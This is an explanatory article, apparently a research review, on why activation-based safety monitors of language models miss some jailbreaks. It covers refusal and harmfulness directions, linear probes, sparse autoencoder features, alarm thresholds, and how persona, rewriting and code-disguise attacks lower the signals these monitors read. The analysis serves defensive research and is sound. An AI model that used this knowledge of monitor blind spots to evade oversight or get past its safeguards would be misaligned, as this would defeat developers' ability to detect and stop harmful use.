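# Why monitors that read a model's activations miss some jailbreaks

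## How activation monitors work and what a jailbreak is

An activation monitor is a safety system for large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It reads activations, which are numbers the model computes internally while processing a conversation, and raises an alarm when they resemble those that harmful requests tend to produce. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Some jailbreaks succeed without triggering the alarm, mostly because of what the monitor measures and the alarm threshold its operator sets.

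### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of several thousand numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) describes a layer's output for each token as the sum of the token's incoming vector, the output of an attention step that brings in information from earlier tokens, and the output of a small network that processes only that token's vector.

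An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a question of 100 tokens produces 8,000 activations. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) built a monitor that reads only layer 31 of this model.

The choice of token matters as much as the choice of layer, because a token's activation can reflect only that token and the ones before it. Chat models also add a few template tokens after the user's text to mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. These tokens have activations too, and the model does quite a lot of processing there. A monitor's read position is the token and layer at which it reads activations.

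### What a jailbreak changes

Developers train chat models to answer ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones, such as a request for help building a weapon. This training doesn't remove the model's ability to comply, so an attacker usually keeps the harmful request and surrounds it with a role for the model to play, a story, or a persuasive excuse. Other attacks append a string of characters, found by computer search, that means nothing to a human reader. *Why do Irrelevant Instructions Inhibit Refusal?* reports that even neutral extra instructions can lower the refusal rate on harmful requests across model types and sizes.

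A jailbreak changes the text a model reads, which changes the model's activations but not its weights, the numbers fixed by training. A monitor may be able to detect the change in activations. But the same change that stops the model from refusing may also weaken the signal the monitor reads, so the monitor can miss the jailbreak.

### Finding a direction

Think of each activation as a point in a space with as many dimensions as the vector has numbers. Researchers often look for a direction in this space along which some concept grows stronger or weaker. The usual recipe is short. Run the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, record the activation at one read position, average each set, and subtract:

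r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

Features that the two sets share, such as consisting of English instructions, roughly cancel. Scaling r to length 1 and taking its dot product with a new activation x gives a single number, which measures how far x lies along this direction.

Arditi and colleagues did this with 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions in 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They computed a candidate direction for every layer and every template marker after the instruction, and kept the one that worked best in validation tests. When they erased the component along r from all activations, the models answered harmful requests that they would otherwise have refused. When they added r, the models refused harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the ground that yoga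 can be dangerous. These results show that the direction helps to produce refusal and is not merely correlated with it.

Subtraction keeps every difference between the two sets, though, including unintended ones. If the harmful prompts contain more violent words, part of r tracks vocabulary. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) cites an argument by Li and colleagues that a difference of means at the end of the instruction can reflect vocabulary in this way.

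### Linear probes, and what they cannot register

A linear probe is a small classifier that gets its direction from training instead of from subtraction. It has a weight vector w, as long as the activation, and a constant b:

s(x) = w · x + b

The monitor raises an alarm when the score s(x) exceeds a threshold τ. Many probes also map the score to the range from 0 to 1, which doesn't change the order of the scores. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues (2025) trained such probes at Anthropic on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them attempts to get information about bioweapons and half harmless. Since a prompt has many tokens, a probe also needs a rule for combining them. It can average the activations, or score every token and take the highest running average. Plain averaging does worse on long inputs because the other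 tokens dilute the signal from a short dangerous passage.

Now suppose that a change in the text moves the activation from x to x + δ. The new score is

w · (x + δ) + b = s(x) + w · δ

Adding δ to the activation changes the score by w · δ. If δ is perpendicular to w, then w · δ = 0 and the score stays the same, however large δ is. For example, let w = (2, 1), b = 0 and x = (3, 1), so that the score is 7. Adding δ = (5, −10) moves the activation to (8, −9), and the score is still 16 − 9 = 7, although δ is more than three times as long as x. In a space of d dimensions, the changes that don't affect the score form a subspace of d − 1 dimensions. More training data will not fix this, because even with a better w, the score depends on only one direction.

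If a plain harmful request scores above the threshold, a wrapper that moves its activation only at right angles to w does not change the score, so the alarm still goes off. The danger is a request whose harmfulness shows up only at right angles to w, because it gets the same score as the harmless text it otherwise resembles.

A second gap concerns changes that the probe does register. When w · δ is negative, the score falls, and an alarm that triggers only on high scores misses the change, however large it is. Suppose the scores of harmless conversations are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If a jailbreak lowers the score to −6, the monitor ranks the conversation as safer than nearly all harmless ones, even though only about one harmless conversation in a billion would score that low. Alarms that measure distance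 from normal activations in every direction can detect such a score, but they have other problems.

### Sparse autoencoders

A probe reduces the activation to one number. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, tries to take the whole activation apart. It is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions:

x = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ + ε(x)

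Each dᵢ is a direction that ideally stands for one concept, and fᵢ(x), which is never negative, gives the strength of that concept in x. Together, dᵢ and fᵢ(x) make up a feature. This b is also a constant, but a vector. The dictionary holds far more directions than x has numbers, but for any given x nearly all the strengths are zero. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) writes the sum as an approximation of x, and the error term ε(x) is what the approximation leaves out. To compute the strengths, the SAE multiplies x by a matrix, adds a constant and applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes SAE training as rewarding accurate reconstruction and penalising the use of many features at once.

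*Finding features causally upstream of refusal* gives examples of features that affect whether a model refuses. The researchers asked Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, about a laboratory experiment with a new bacterium, and it answered. When they increased the activation of an "infectious disease" feature, it refused and mentioned a potentially dangerous pathogen. For a question about hugging, features for greetings and social gestures were aligned against refusal. The researchers wrote all three of their prompts by hand to be near the border between refusal and compliance, so the results are better evidence that such features exist than of how refusal works in general.

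A monitor that reads SAE features misses anything the dictionary doesn't capture, which is left in ε(x). It also has a version of the low-score problem, because ReLU turns every negative value into zero. A feature that other features have strongly suppressed therefore gives the same reading as one that is irrelevant to the text. Hamblin, Saha and colleagues (2024) found this asymmetry in vision models, where standard interpretability tools were much better suited to studying what excites a feature than what inhibits it.

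### Harmfulness is not refusal

The refusal direction may not be a reliable detector of harm. Arditi and colleagues named the direction for its function and said that it might represent "harm", "danger", or nothing with a simple meaning. In one experiment, they appended a machine-found suffix to 128 harmful instructions for a small Qwen model, and the reading along the refusal direction dropped to about the level of harmless instructions. A random suffix of the same length had no such effect. This was one suffix on one model, but a monitor that read this direction at the last token would have failed to flag these instructions just when the attack worked.

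Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, separated harmfulness from refusal by studying harmful requests that a model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses. They read the activations at two positions. At the last token of the user's instruction, the activations for accepted harmful requests were close to those for refused harmful ones. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template markers, the activations for the same requests were close to those for accepted harmless ones. The earlier position thus carries a harmfulness signal, which tracks whether the request is harmful, and the later one carries a refusal signal, which tracks whether the model is about to refuse.

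In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the harmfulness direction and the refusal direction is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A shift of ten units along the harmfulness direction therefore changes the reading along the refusal direction by about one unit, so a probe for either direction barely detects changes along the other.

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the activations makes a model refuse, so refusal rates cannot show that the two play different roles. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". The model normally answered "No" for a request to make a cake. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". The model normally answered "Certainly" for a request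 to make a bomb, but adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No". The refusal direction therefore seems to push the model towards words of denial, whatever the question. In the online discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer. This objection casts more doubt on the name "refusal" than on the finding that the two directions are separate. The researchers agreed that the direction may be shallow in this sense, and that whether models encode a deeper notion of declining is an open question.

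Jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal overall, but the harmfulness signal stayed strong for some prompts. Two later papers find a similar split. *HARC* (2026) can separate the two concepts in both the prompt and the reply, and *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) finds that attack templates suppress some of the attention components involved in safety while others still carry signs of harm. A monitor for harmfulness should therefore catch jailbreaks that a monitor for refusal misses. Zhao and colleagues built a harmfulness monitor that reached 75% accuracy on prompts that use persuasion against the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that reads the text. But the harmfulness signal survives only some jailbreaks. Ball and colleagues found that effective jailbreaks suppress the model's representation of harmfulness.

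### Why developers use them anyway

The main attraction of probes is their low running cost. A monitor that is itself a language model has to process the conversation again, whereas a linear probe uses activations that the guarded model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that guarding Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku adds about 25% to the cost, and they give an illustrative figure of 0.1% for a linear probe. McKenzie and colleagues found that probes performed about as well as medium-sized language-model monitors with roughly a millionth of the computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports a saving of more than 10,000-fold, and its findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini. Probes are also fast, because they can score a reply while the model is still writing it.

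Developers also hope that activations track meaning more than wording. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) supports this for refusal, since a direction that works in many languages cannot depend on particular English words. Directions taken from activations at the instruction may still depend on wording. *Activation Monitoring* found that the errors of probes and text classifiers are uncorrelated, so a probe is useful alongside a classifier even where it is no better by itself.

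### Setting the threshold

Every monitor needs a threshold, which is hard to choose because jailbreaks are rare. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 conversations, of which 200 are successful jailbreaks. A monitor with a recall of 95% flags 95% of the jailbreaks, or 190 of them. If its false-positive rate is 1%, it also flags 1% of the 999,800 harmless conversations, or about 10,000, so fewer than one in fifty flagged conversations is a jailbreak.

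The false-positive rate would have to drop to about 0.02% just for true alarms to be as common as false ones. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) calibrates its systems to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot traffic, which would mean about 1,000 false alarms in the example. Lowering the false-positive rate requires a higher threshold, which reduces recall. The example's 95% recall is generous. The best probe of McKenzie and colleagues caught only 43% of its targets at a 1% false-positive rate. That probe was built to detect high-stakes conversations, not jailbreaks, so the figure does not carry over directly, but the same recall would miss 114 of the 200 jailbreaks.

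Published scores tend to obscure this because researchers usually report AUROC, the probability that a random harmful case scores higher than a random harmless one, which doesn't depend on a threshold. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested a monitor on AI agents that had read planted malicious instructions. Its AUROC was high, at 0.922, but at the threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack at least once. Gao had planned on at least 40 such cases and labels the test too small, but chance is unlikely to explain missing all 38. False alarms also accumulate when a monitor checks the same task repeatedly. Gao calculates that a 5% false alarm rate per check becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten independent checks.

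A good threshold can also stop working when the language model is updated. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept probes and thresholds fixed while the underlying language model was updated. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell to half or less in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, which would mean about 150,000 false alarms in the example. Yet AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any comparison. An update can shift all scores by a similar amount, which preserves their ranking but leaves the threshold in the wrong place.

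Operators who can tolerate few false alarms set the threshold high. Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a miss when they chose theirs. A jailbreak can then evade the monitor without erasing the signal it detects, as long as the score falls below the threshold. Operators can instead set the threshold low and have the probe send anything suspicious to a larger, slower model, so that a false alarm uses extra computation without users noticing. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that a first filter of this kind could work at false-positive rates of 20 to 40%. This helps catch jailbreaks that weaken the signal a little. But Cunningham and colleagues warn that a jailbreak could bring the score into the range of ordinary harmless traffic, in which case the probe would not send the conversation to the larger model.

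## Three kinds of jailbreak that quiet different signals

A monitor that reads either the harmfulness signal or the refusal signal can catch only the jailbreaks that leave that signal strong. In *HARC*, Shei Pern Chua and colleagues measured both signals for three well-known attacks. On their main test model, each attack produced a different combination of signal strengths.

Persona framing asks the model to play a character who ignores the rules. The persona prompts came from DAN ("Do Anything Now"), a family of jailbreaks that circulated online. The rewritten requests came from PAIR, in which a second language model keeps rephrasing a request until the target model complies. The code-disguised requests came from CodeAttack, which presents a request as a programming task.

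### Measuring both signals in the prompt and the reply

Chua and colleagues worked mainly with Llama-3.1-8B from Meta and Qwen-2.5-7B from Alibaba. For the prompt, they subtracted the average activations on 300 harmless prompts from the average on 300 harmful ones. They read harmfulness at the last token of the instruction and refusal at the template token after it, the two positions that Zhao and colleagues had identified.

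They then looked for the same two concepts in the reply. Here they averaged the activations over the first 32 reply tokens, roughly two sentences of text, and compared three kinds of reply: harmless answers, refusals, and harmful answers. Safety-trained models rarely give harmful answers to plain requests, so the researchers obtained them by erasing the refusal direction while the model wrote. The two reply directions, each scaled to length 1, are

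harmfulness = (mean over harmful answers) − (mean over harmless answers)

refusal = (mean over refusals) − (mean over harmful answers)

Refusals and harmful answers both respond to harmful prompts, so the topic of the request roughly cancels in the second subtraction.

The layer matters a great deal. In Llama, the cosine similarity between the prompt's harmfulness and refusal directions peaks around layer 12 of 32 and drops between layers 20 and 28. To see why this affects the experiment, let c be the cosine similarity, and let a be an activation's reading along the harmfulness direction. Its reading along the refusal direction is then

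c · a + √(1 − c²) · b

where b is the reading along the part of the refusal direction at right angles to harmfulness. If c is close to 1, the second term nearly vanishes and both directions give the same number, so no attack could appear to lower one signal and spare the other. At layer 27, harmfulness and refusal are almost at right angles, while the prompt and reply versions of each concept still point in similar directions. The main comparison of attacks on Llama therefore uses layer 27.

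### Where each attack lands

Each prompt can be plotted by its two readings, with harmfulness on one axis and refusal on the other. Plain harmful requests score high on both in Llama, and harmless requests score low on both. Successful persona prompts have a high harmfulness reading but a low refusal reading. Successful rewritten prompts have a high refusal reading but a negative harmfulness reading. Code-disguised prompts score low on both, close to the harmless requests.

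Chua and colleagues write in their list of contributions that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction. Their plot contradicts this for rewriting, which raises the refusal reading. The model answered the rewritten prompts in the plot, so a high refusal reading at layer 27 is evidently not enough to produce a refusal. This complicates the idea that the reading shows whether the model is about to refuse.

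The negative harmfulness reading also needs caution. The researchers think PAIR causes it by making harmful requests resemble safety-minded or educational material. But the effect appears in nearly all layers and is among its strongest in layers 0 to 4, where activations contain little information from earlier tokens. Readings there depend heavily on the last token, so part of the effect may come from how the prompts end rather than what they ask. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different collections, AdvBench and UltraChat, which makes such accidental differences likely.

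The results from Qwen are also less consistent. Prompts disguised as code again fall among the harmless prompts. But persona and rewritten prompts both have moderate to high readings on both axes of the plot, while a separate layer-by-layer analysis gives rewritten prompts a negative harmfulness reading. The evidence for a clear contrast between persona framing and rewriting therefore comes mostly from Llama.

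### Which monitor misses which attack

Suppose two monitors read Llama's activations on the prompt at layer 27. One raises an alarm when the harmfulness reading exceeds a threshold, and the other when the refusal reading does. If each threshold lies between the readings for harmless prompts and those for plain harmful prompts, the positions on the plane imply the following.

| Attack | Harmfulness reading | Refusal reading | Harmfulness monitor | Refusal monitor |
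|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | High | Low | Alarm | Silent |
| Rewriting | Negative | High | Silent | Alarm |
| Code disguise | Low | Low | Silent | Silent |

These entries describe typical prompts of each kind. Chua and colleagues did not measure recall at a fixed false-positive rate, so the table shows where to expect misses but not how many.

An alarm that goes off when either reading is high would catch persona framing and rewriting, but one that adds the readings together might miss both. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a persona prompt has a harmfulness reading of 0.8 and a refusal reading of −0.5, and that a rewritten prompt has the reverse. Both sums are 0.3, while a plain harmful request with 0.8 on each axis has a sum of 1.6. A threshold of 0.5 would therefore do well in tests on plain requests but miss both jailbreaks. A linear probe trained only on plain requests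 could learn such a sum, since both signals help to separate its training examples. No combination of the two readings helps much with code disguise, and neither does measuring harmfulness at a different layer, because the harmfulness reading stays near zero in every layer of Llama.

A prompt can still contain signs of harm when its reading along one direction is low. *Beyond the Prompt* (Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues, 2026) tested linear probes on diffusion language models, which fill in many positions of a reply in parallel instead of writing from left to right. Its prompt probe averaged the activations of all prompt tokens and was trained on 1,024 plain harmful requests and 1,024 harmless ones. Against the model LLaDA-8B, PAIR succeeded every time without a defence and in 1.67% of cases with the probe in place, so rewriting had evidently not removed the signs of harm from these prompts.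 The models, training data and reading method all differ from those in *HARC*, and it is unclear which difference explains the better result. The result still suggests that the failure of one averaged direction at one token is not enough reason for a developer to give up on prompt monitoring for rewritten requests.

### How common is a drop in harmfulness?

Three attacks are a small sample. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of jailbreak, using 352 harmful requests and seven chat models. They had ChatGPT rewrite each harmful request as a harmless one with mostly the same words and sentence structure, then took the difference between the two sets' average activations. This controls for vocabulary better than comparing two unrelated sets of prompts.

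In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the harmfulness reading at the end of the instruction. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B. The size of the drop did not correspond to how well a jailbreak worked. A wrapper that hides the request among other writing tasks, including a sonnet and a haiku, caused one of the largest drops but succeeded only about a third of the time on Vicuna 13B. An "evil confidant" persona lowered the reading much less in Qwen 14B and succeeded about 96% of the time. The jailbreaks most likely to evade a harmfulness monitor are therefore not necessarily the ones that work best on the model.

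The persona result seems to conflict with *HARC*, where persona framing left harmfulness high. The read position may explain much of the difference. In the preprint of the same study, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) specify that their last instruction token is the tag that marks the end of the instruction. *HARC* reads refusal, not harmfulness, in the template after the instruction. Zhao and colleagues also found that models refuse far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction are removed, which suggests that much of the refusal signal forms there. Ball and colleagues' harmfulness reading may therefore include a good deal of refusal, which persona framing does lower. Aware of this problem, they repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over all tokens of the instruction. The drops in harmfulness shrank in every model except MPT 7B, but they did not disappear.

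Ball and colleagues also tested whether the drop helps cause the jailbreak. For each type, they averaged the change in activation that the wrapper produces and called the result v. They then subtracted v from the activations at every token while the model processed other jailbreaks that had worked before. If v contains something that jailbreaks share, these should now fail, and most did. In Vicuna 13B, about 2% still succeeded, compared with 66% when the researchers subtracted a random vector of the same length.

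To find out how much of this effect came from harmfulness, they removed the harmfulness component from v:

v′ = v − (v · u)u

Here u is the harmfulness direction, scaled to length 1. Subtracting v′ instead of v left 48% of the jailbreaks working in Vicuna 13B and 58% in Llama 2 13B, where subtracting v had stopped all of them. So in these models much of the shared effect depends on the harmfulness direction. In MPT 7B, removing the component made little difference, with about 7% of jailbreaks still working instead of 5%. Subtracting v′ still stopped more jailbreaks than subtracting a random vector in all seven models, so jailbreaks also share something else. But Ball and colleagues warn that a single direction may capture only part of harmfulness, in which case v′ still contains some of it. This concern is worth taking seriously because Zhao and colleagues found that harmfulness directions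 vary between categories of risk, while refusal directions are more consistent.

### The signals return during the reply

The harmfulness reading can be low for a jailbreak prompt but rise once the model is writing its reply. In Llama's replies to persona and rewritten prompts, Chua and colleagues found high readings for both harmfulness and refusal, close to those in replies to plain harmful prompts. Replies to code-disguise prompts had only moderate readings but still differed from harmless replies. Qwen showed the same pattern.

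*Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via In-Decoding Safety-Awareness Probing* (2026) reports a similar effect visible in the output, where several models sometimes added a disclaimer after producing harmful text. Its explanation is that once a reply is under way, the pressure to continue fluently outweighs any tendency to stop. Chua and colleagues likewise think the refusal signal returns too late to change the reply.

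It may still be early enough for a monitor, which can stop the reply from outside. A monitor that reads the first 32 reply tokens before the user sees them would delay the answer only slightly. This evidence suggests it would have a better chance of catching rewriting and code disguise than a harmfulness monitor that reads only the prompt. The harmfulness signal looks like a better one to watch than the refusal signal, because harmful answers lie at the low end of the reply's refusal direction by construction. In Llama's late layers, the replies to code-disguised prompts have negative refusal readings.

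How well this would work in practice is uncertain, because the comparison made detection easier. Different attacks produce their strongest signals at different points in the reply, and the researchers read each attack's signal at the token where it peaked. In practice, no one would know in advance which attack was coming, and so which token to read. A monitor could use the highest reading over all 32 tokens, but false alarms would then accumulate, as they do over repeated checks. The threshold would have to rise to compensate, and the moderate signal from code disguise would be the first to fall below it.

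Reading the reply also doesn't make reading the prompt redundant. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) found that an attack acting only on the reply leaves the prompt-side harmfulness signal intact. Hazimeh and colleagues compared the two readings in diffusion models. These models have activations at the reply positions before they write any text, so a second probe could read them at the start. PAIR attacks succeeded 30% of the time against this reply probe and 1.67% of the time against the prompt probe. The order reversed for an attack designed for diffusion models, which succeeded 6% of the time against the reply probe and 63% against the prompt probe. Using a weighted average of the two scores cut the average success rate over nine sets of harmful prompts from 63.29% without a defence to 3.31%, compared with 11.27% for the prompt probe alone.

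Even with the combination, an attack that nests the request inside a harmless-looking task succeeded 87% of the time on another diffusion model, Dream-7B. Ordinary chat models have no activations at reply positions until they start writing, so a monitor for them has to wait for the first tokens.

### Training the two signals to rise together

Chua and colleagues used their findings to build a defence, also called HARC (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), which retrains the model so that harmful requests activate both directions. The training adjusts added weights, equal in number to about 1% of the model's own, and concentrates on up to four layers where harmfulness and refusal are clearly separate.

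For a harmful prompt, the training penalty is

max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the activation at each read position and the corresponding direction, and m is a target of 0.5. If a harmful prompt has p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1, the first term is 0 and the second is 0.4, so training pushes the refusal signal up. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies whenever either value is positive. The same terms apply to the average over the first 32 reply tokens. Training also rewards the model for refusing harmful prompts and penalises changes to its answers to harmless ones. The formula penalises each signal separately, so "coupling" describes the intended result more than the mechanism.

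The researchers tested the defence with 100 requests for each of four attacks. OpenAI's GPT-4o graded every reply from 1 for a refusal to 5 for full compliance, and the researchers rescaled the average grade to between 0 and 1. This score, which they call an attack success rate, measures the average degree of compliance rather than the share of attacks that succeed.

| Attack | Llama before | Llama after | Qwen before | Qwen after |
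|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting (PAIR) | 0.470 | 0.060 | 0.748 | 0.140 |
| Persuasion | 0.655 | 0.010 | 0.728 | 0.040 |
| Nested stories | 0.245 | 0.010 | 0.637 | 0.010 |
| Code disguise | 0.350 | 0.290 | 0.417 | 0.340 |
| Average | 0.430 | 0.092 | 0.632 | 0.133 |

The average attack score fell by a factor of 4.67 on Llama and 4.75 on Qwen. Capability scores barely changed, and refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous fell from 10.9% to 3.5% on Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% on Qwen. But the score for code disguise fell by less than a fifth on both models, and it accounts for more than three quarters of the remaining total on Llama. The defence worked better against code disguise on the larger Llama-3.1-70B, where the score fell from 0.688 to 0.242. DAN is not among the four attacks, so the table doesn't show how well the defence stops persona framing.

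Only part of the improvement comes from the coupling terms. On three of the attacks, Chua and colleagues also tested training Llama only to refuse harmful prompts and to keep its answers to harmless ones. This lowered the average from 0.492 to 0.233, while the full method lowered it to 0.120, so the simpler training achieved about 70% of the reduction. On Qwen it achieved about half. Coupling the signals in the reply alone worked best against code disguise on Llama, as expected if that attack leaves traces only in the reply. But coupling them in the prompt alone worked best on Qwen, so the Llama result may be chance.

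Training with the defence also moved persona and rewritten prompts towards the plain harmful ones on the plane in both models. A monitor for either signal should therefore catch more of them, although the researchers did not test one. Code-disguised prompts stayed among the harmless ones. The researchers did not test the defence against attackers who know about it, and they found that anyone able to retrain the model can undo it with a small number of examples.

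Chua and colleagues attribute the failure on code disguise to weak training pressure. They argue that the penalty has little to amplify because the activations for these prompts are nearly at right angles to both directions. But for an activation x at angle θ to a direction, the slope of the cosine similarity with respect to x has size sin θ / |x|, which is largest at a right angle. The penalty would therefore push hardest on such activations if they occurred in training. A likelier reason is that the training data contained none of the CodeAttack test prompts, and what the model learned from other harmful requests did not carry over to requests that look like code. Chua and colleagues propose including such disguises when extracting the directions, which would also fit this explanation, but they have not tried it.

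## How added words turn refusal features down

Text added around a harmful request can weaken the model's refusal signal even when the request is still clearly stated. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) broke this signal down into individual features in the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They found that the features that cause refusal are much weaker in successful jailbreaks than in the same requests asked plainly. A monitor that reads these features is therefore most likely to miss a harmful request when the model complies with it.

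### Finding the features that cause refusal

SAEs give thousands of features at every layer, and most have nothing to do with refusal. Yeo and colleagues narrowed them down in two steps. They first computed a refusal direction using Arditi and colleagues' method, and kept the ten features at each layer whose directions were closest to it. This left 260 candidates in Gemma-2-2B, which has 26 layers, and 320 in Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32.

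A feature can lie close to the refusal direction without having much effect on the reply. The second step therefore estimates how much each candidate affects the first word. Refusals usually begin with "I", as in "I cannot help", so the researchers used the measure

m = P(first word of a compliant reply) − P("I")

They compared the model's normal activations on a harmful prompt with its activations after they had erased the refusal direction, which makes it comply. If a feature has strength f in the first case and f′ in the second, its estimated effect is

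effect ≈ g · (f′ − f)

where g is the slope of m with respect to the feature's strength, averaged over ten points between the two cases. For example, if the strength drops from 4 to 1 and the slope is −0.1, the feature accounts for a rise of 0.3 in m. The 20 features with the largest effects, averaged over the prompt's tokens, form the set for that prompt.

Both steps mattered. Without the first step, the estimate for Gemma picked out features for creativity and programming syntax, probably because the estimate depends on a single word of output. Simply taking the features closest to the refusal direction across all layers worked on Llama but not on Gemma.

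To test the sets, the researchers multiplied the features' strengths by a negative number and let the model write a full reply. With a factor of −3, Gemma complied with 68% of harmful requests, and its accuracy on science questions stayed at 73%. Yeo and colleagues report in the published version that it complied with only 29% with a factor of −1. These features clearly influence refusal. But an SAE feature's strength is never negative without intervention, so the test pushes these features further than any prompt could.

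### From harm to refusal

Some of the 20 features might respond to a harmful topic and others to the decision to refuse. To separate them, Yeo and colleagues built one set of features for each of seven categories of harm, such as fraud and physical harm. Seven features on Gemma and ten on Llama appeared in all seven sets. The researchers called these the refusal features and the rest the harm features.

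The researchers then changed either the harm features or the refusal features while holding the other group at its original values. In every category, changing the refusal features made the models comply more than changing the harm features did. On Llama, changing the harm features alone had little effect, as expected if they act mainly through the refusal features. But the harm group is mixed. Some of its features appear in several categories and concern legal terms or consequences, so there may be further steps between recognising harm and refusing.

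The next experiment tested the link between the groups. If the refusal features have a combined strength of A before a change and A′ after it, the suppression rate is

(A − A′) / A

The researchers multiplied the harm features by −3 and measured the refusal features at the template tokens after the request, where they are strongest. The refusal features fell by 48% on Gemma and 51% on Llama. Changing a random set of features 100 times as large, as a control, reduced them by only 5% and 19%. The probability that the response began with "I" dropped by 0.71 on Gemma and 0.37 on Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for the random sets.

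This is causal evidence, since the prompt stayed the same and only the harm features changed. The link looks less specific on Llama, where the random set produced more than a third of the effect. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply if something weakens the refusal features downstream.

### A worked alarm

To see what jailbreaks do to the two groups, Yeo and colleagues took prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful requests that a language model had rewritten to look harmless. About 70% of these prompts worked on each model. The researchers had GPT-4o turn the prompts back into openly harmful requests and kept only those the models refused. This gave them pairs of prompts with roughly the same aim, one disguised and one plain.

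In successful jailbreaks, the refusal features were 73% weaker than in the plain version on Gemma and 40% weaker on Llama, compared with 18% and 10% in failed jailbreaks. The harm features were 49% weaker on Gemma and 10% weaker on Llama in successful jailbreaks, compared with 30% and 5% in failed ones.

Suppose one alarm reads the refusal features and another reads the harm features, each scaled so that a plain harmful request gives 100. The averages then imply these readings.

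| Prompt | Refusal reading, Gemma | Refusal reading, Llama | Harm reading, Gemma | Harm reading, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Failed jailbreak | 82 | 90 | 70 | 95 |
| Successful jailbreak | 27 | 60 | 51 | 90 |

With a threshold of 50, the refusal alarm on Gemma goes off for the plain request and the failed jailbreak, which the model refuses anyway, but not for the successful jailbreak. On Llama, the same threshold would catch the average successful jailbreak, but a threshold of 70 would not. The harm alarm has a wide margin on Llama and almost none on Gemma.

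Individual prompts vary a lot around these averages. In four examples from Yeo and colleagues, the refusal features fall by between 45% and 95%, which would give readings from 55 down to 5. An operator might try a threshold of 20, since the researchers found that refusal features activate little or not at all on harmless prompts. That would catch the average successful jailbreak on Gemma. But the harmless prompts in the study were ordinary instructions, and such a low threshold might also flag harmless fiction or questions about computer security.

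The way the pairs are grouped weakens the comparison. In the successful group, the model refused the original request but answered the jailbreak, while in the failed group it refused both. Features chosen because they cause refusal should therefore differ more in the successful group, almost by definition. The larger fall in these features is correlated with compliance, but the comparison alone can't show that it caused the model to comply.

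The two versions aren't always the same request, either. One disguised prompt is a request for a way to create many TikTok accounts and extract videos for data analysis. GPT-4o's plain version adds that the data collection is unauthorised and the extraction illicit. The refusal features are 91% weaker in the disguised version, but part of that gap may be because the disguised request really is less harmful.

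### When a wrong answer is a correct alarm

Yeo and colleagues also compared a dense probe, which reads the whole activation, with a sparse probe, which reads only the refusal features. They trained both on plain harmful and harmless prompts, then tested them on plain harmful prompts and successful jailbreaks. On the jailbreaks, the dense probe scored 0.52 for Gemma and 0.03 for Llama, while the sparse probe scored 0.85 and 0.66. The researchers conclude that refusal features give a clearer and more robust signal.

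Whether a score of 0.03 is a failure depends on which answer counts as correct. Yeo and colleagues write that a probe that captures refusal should classify the jailbreaks as harmless, and the random baseline's scores confirm that they labelled the jailbreaks that way. The baseline scored 0.99 on Llama's plain harmful prompts and 0.01 on its jailbreaks. For Gemma, the scores were 0 and 1, respectively. A probe that gives nearly every prompt the same answer can produce such scores only if the two groups have opposite labels.

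These labels make sense for predicting whether the model will refuse. But a safety monitor should flag successful jailbreaks, which the model doesn't refuse. The results look different when the scores are converted into the share of prompts that each probe classifies as harmful.

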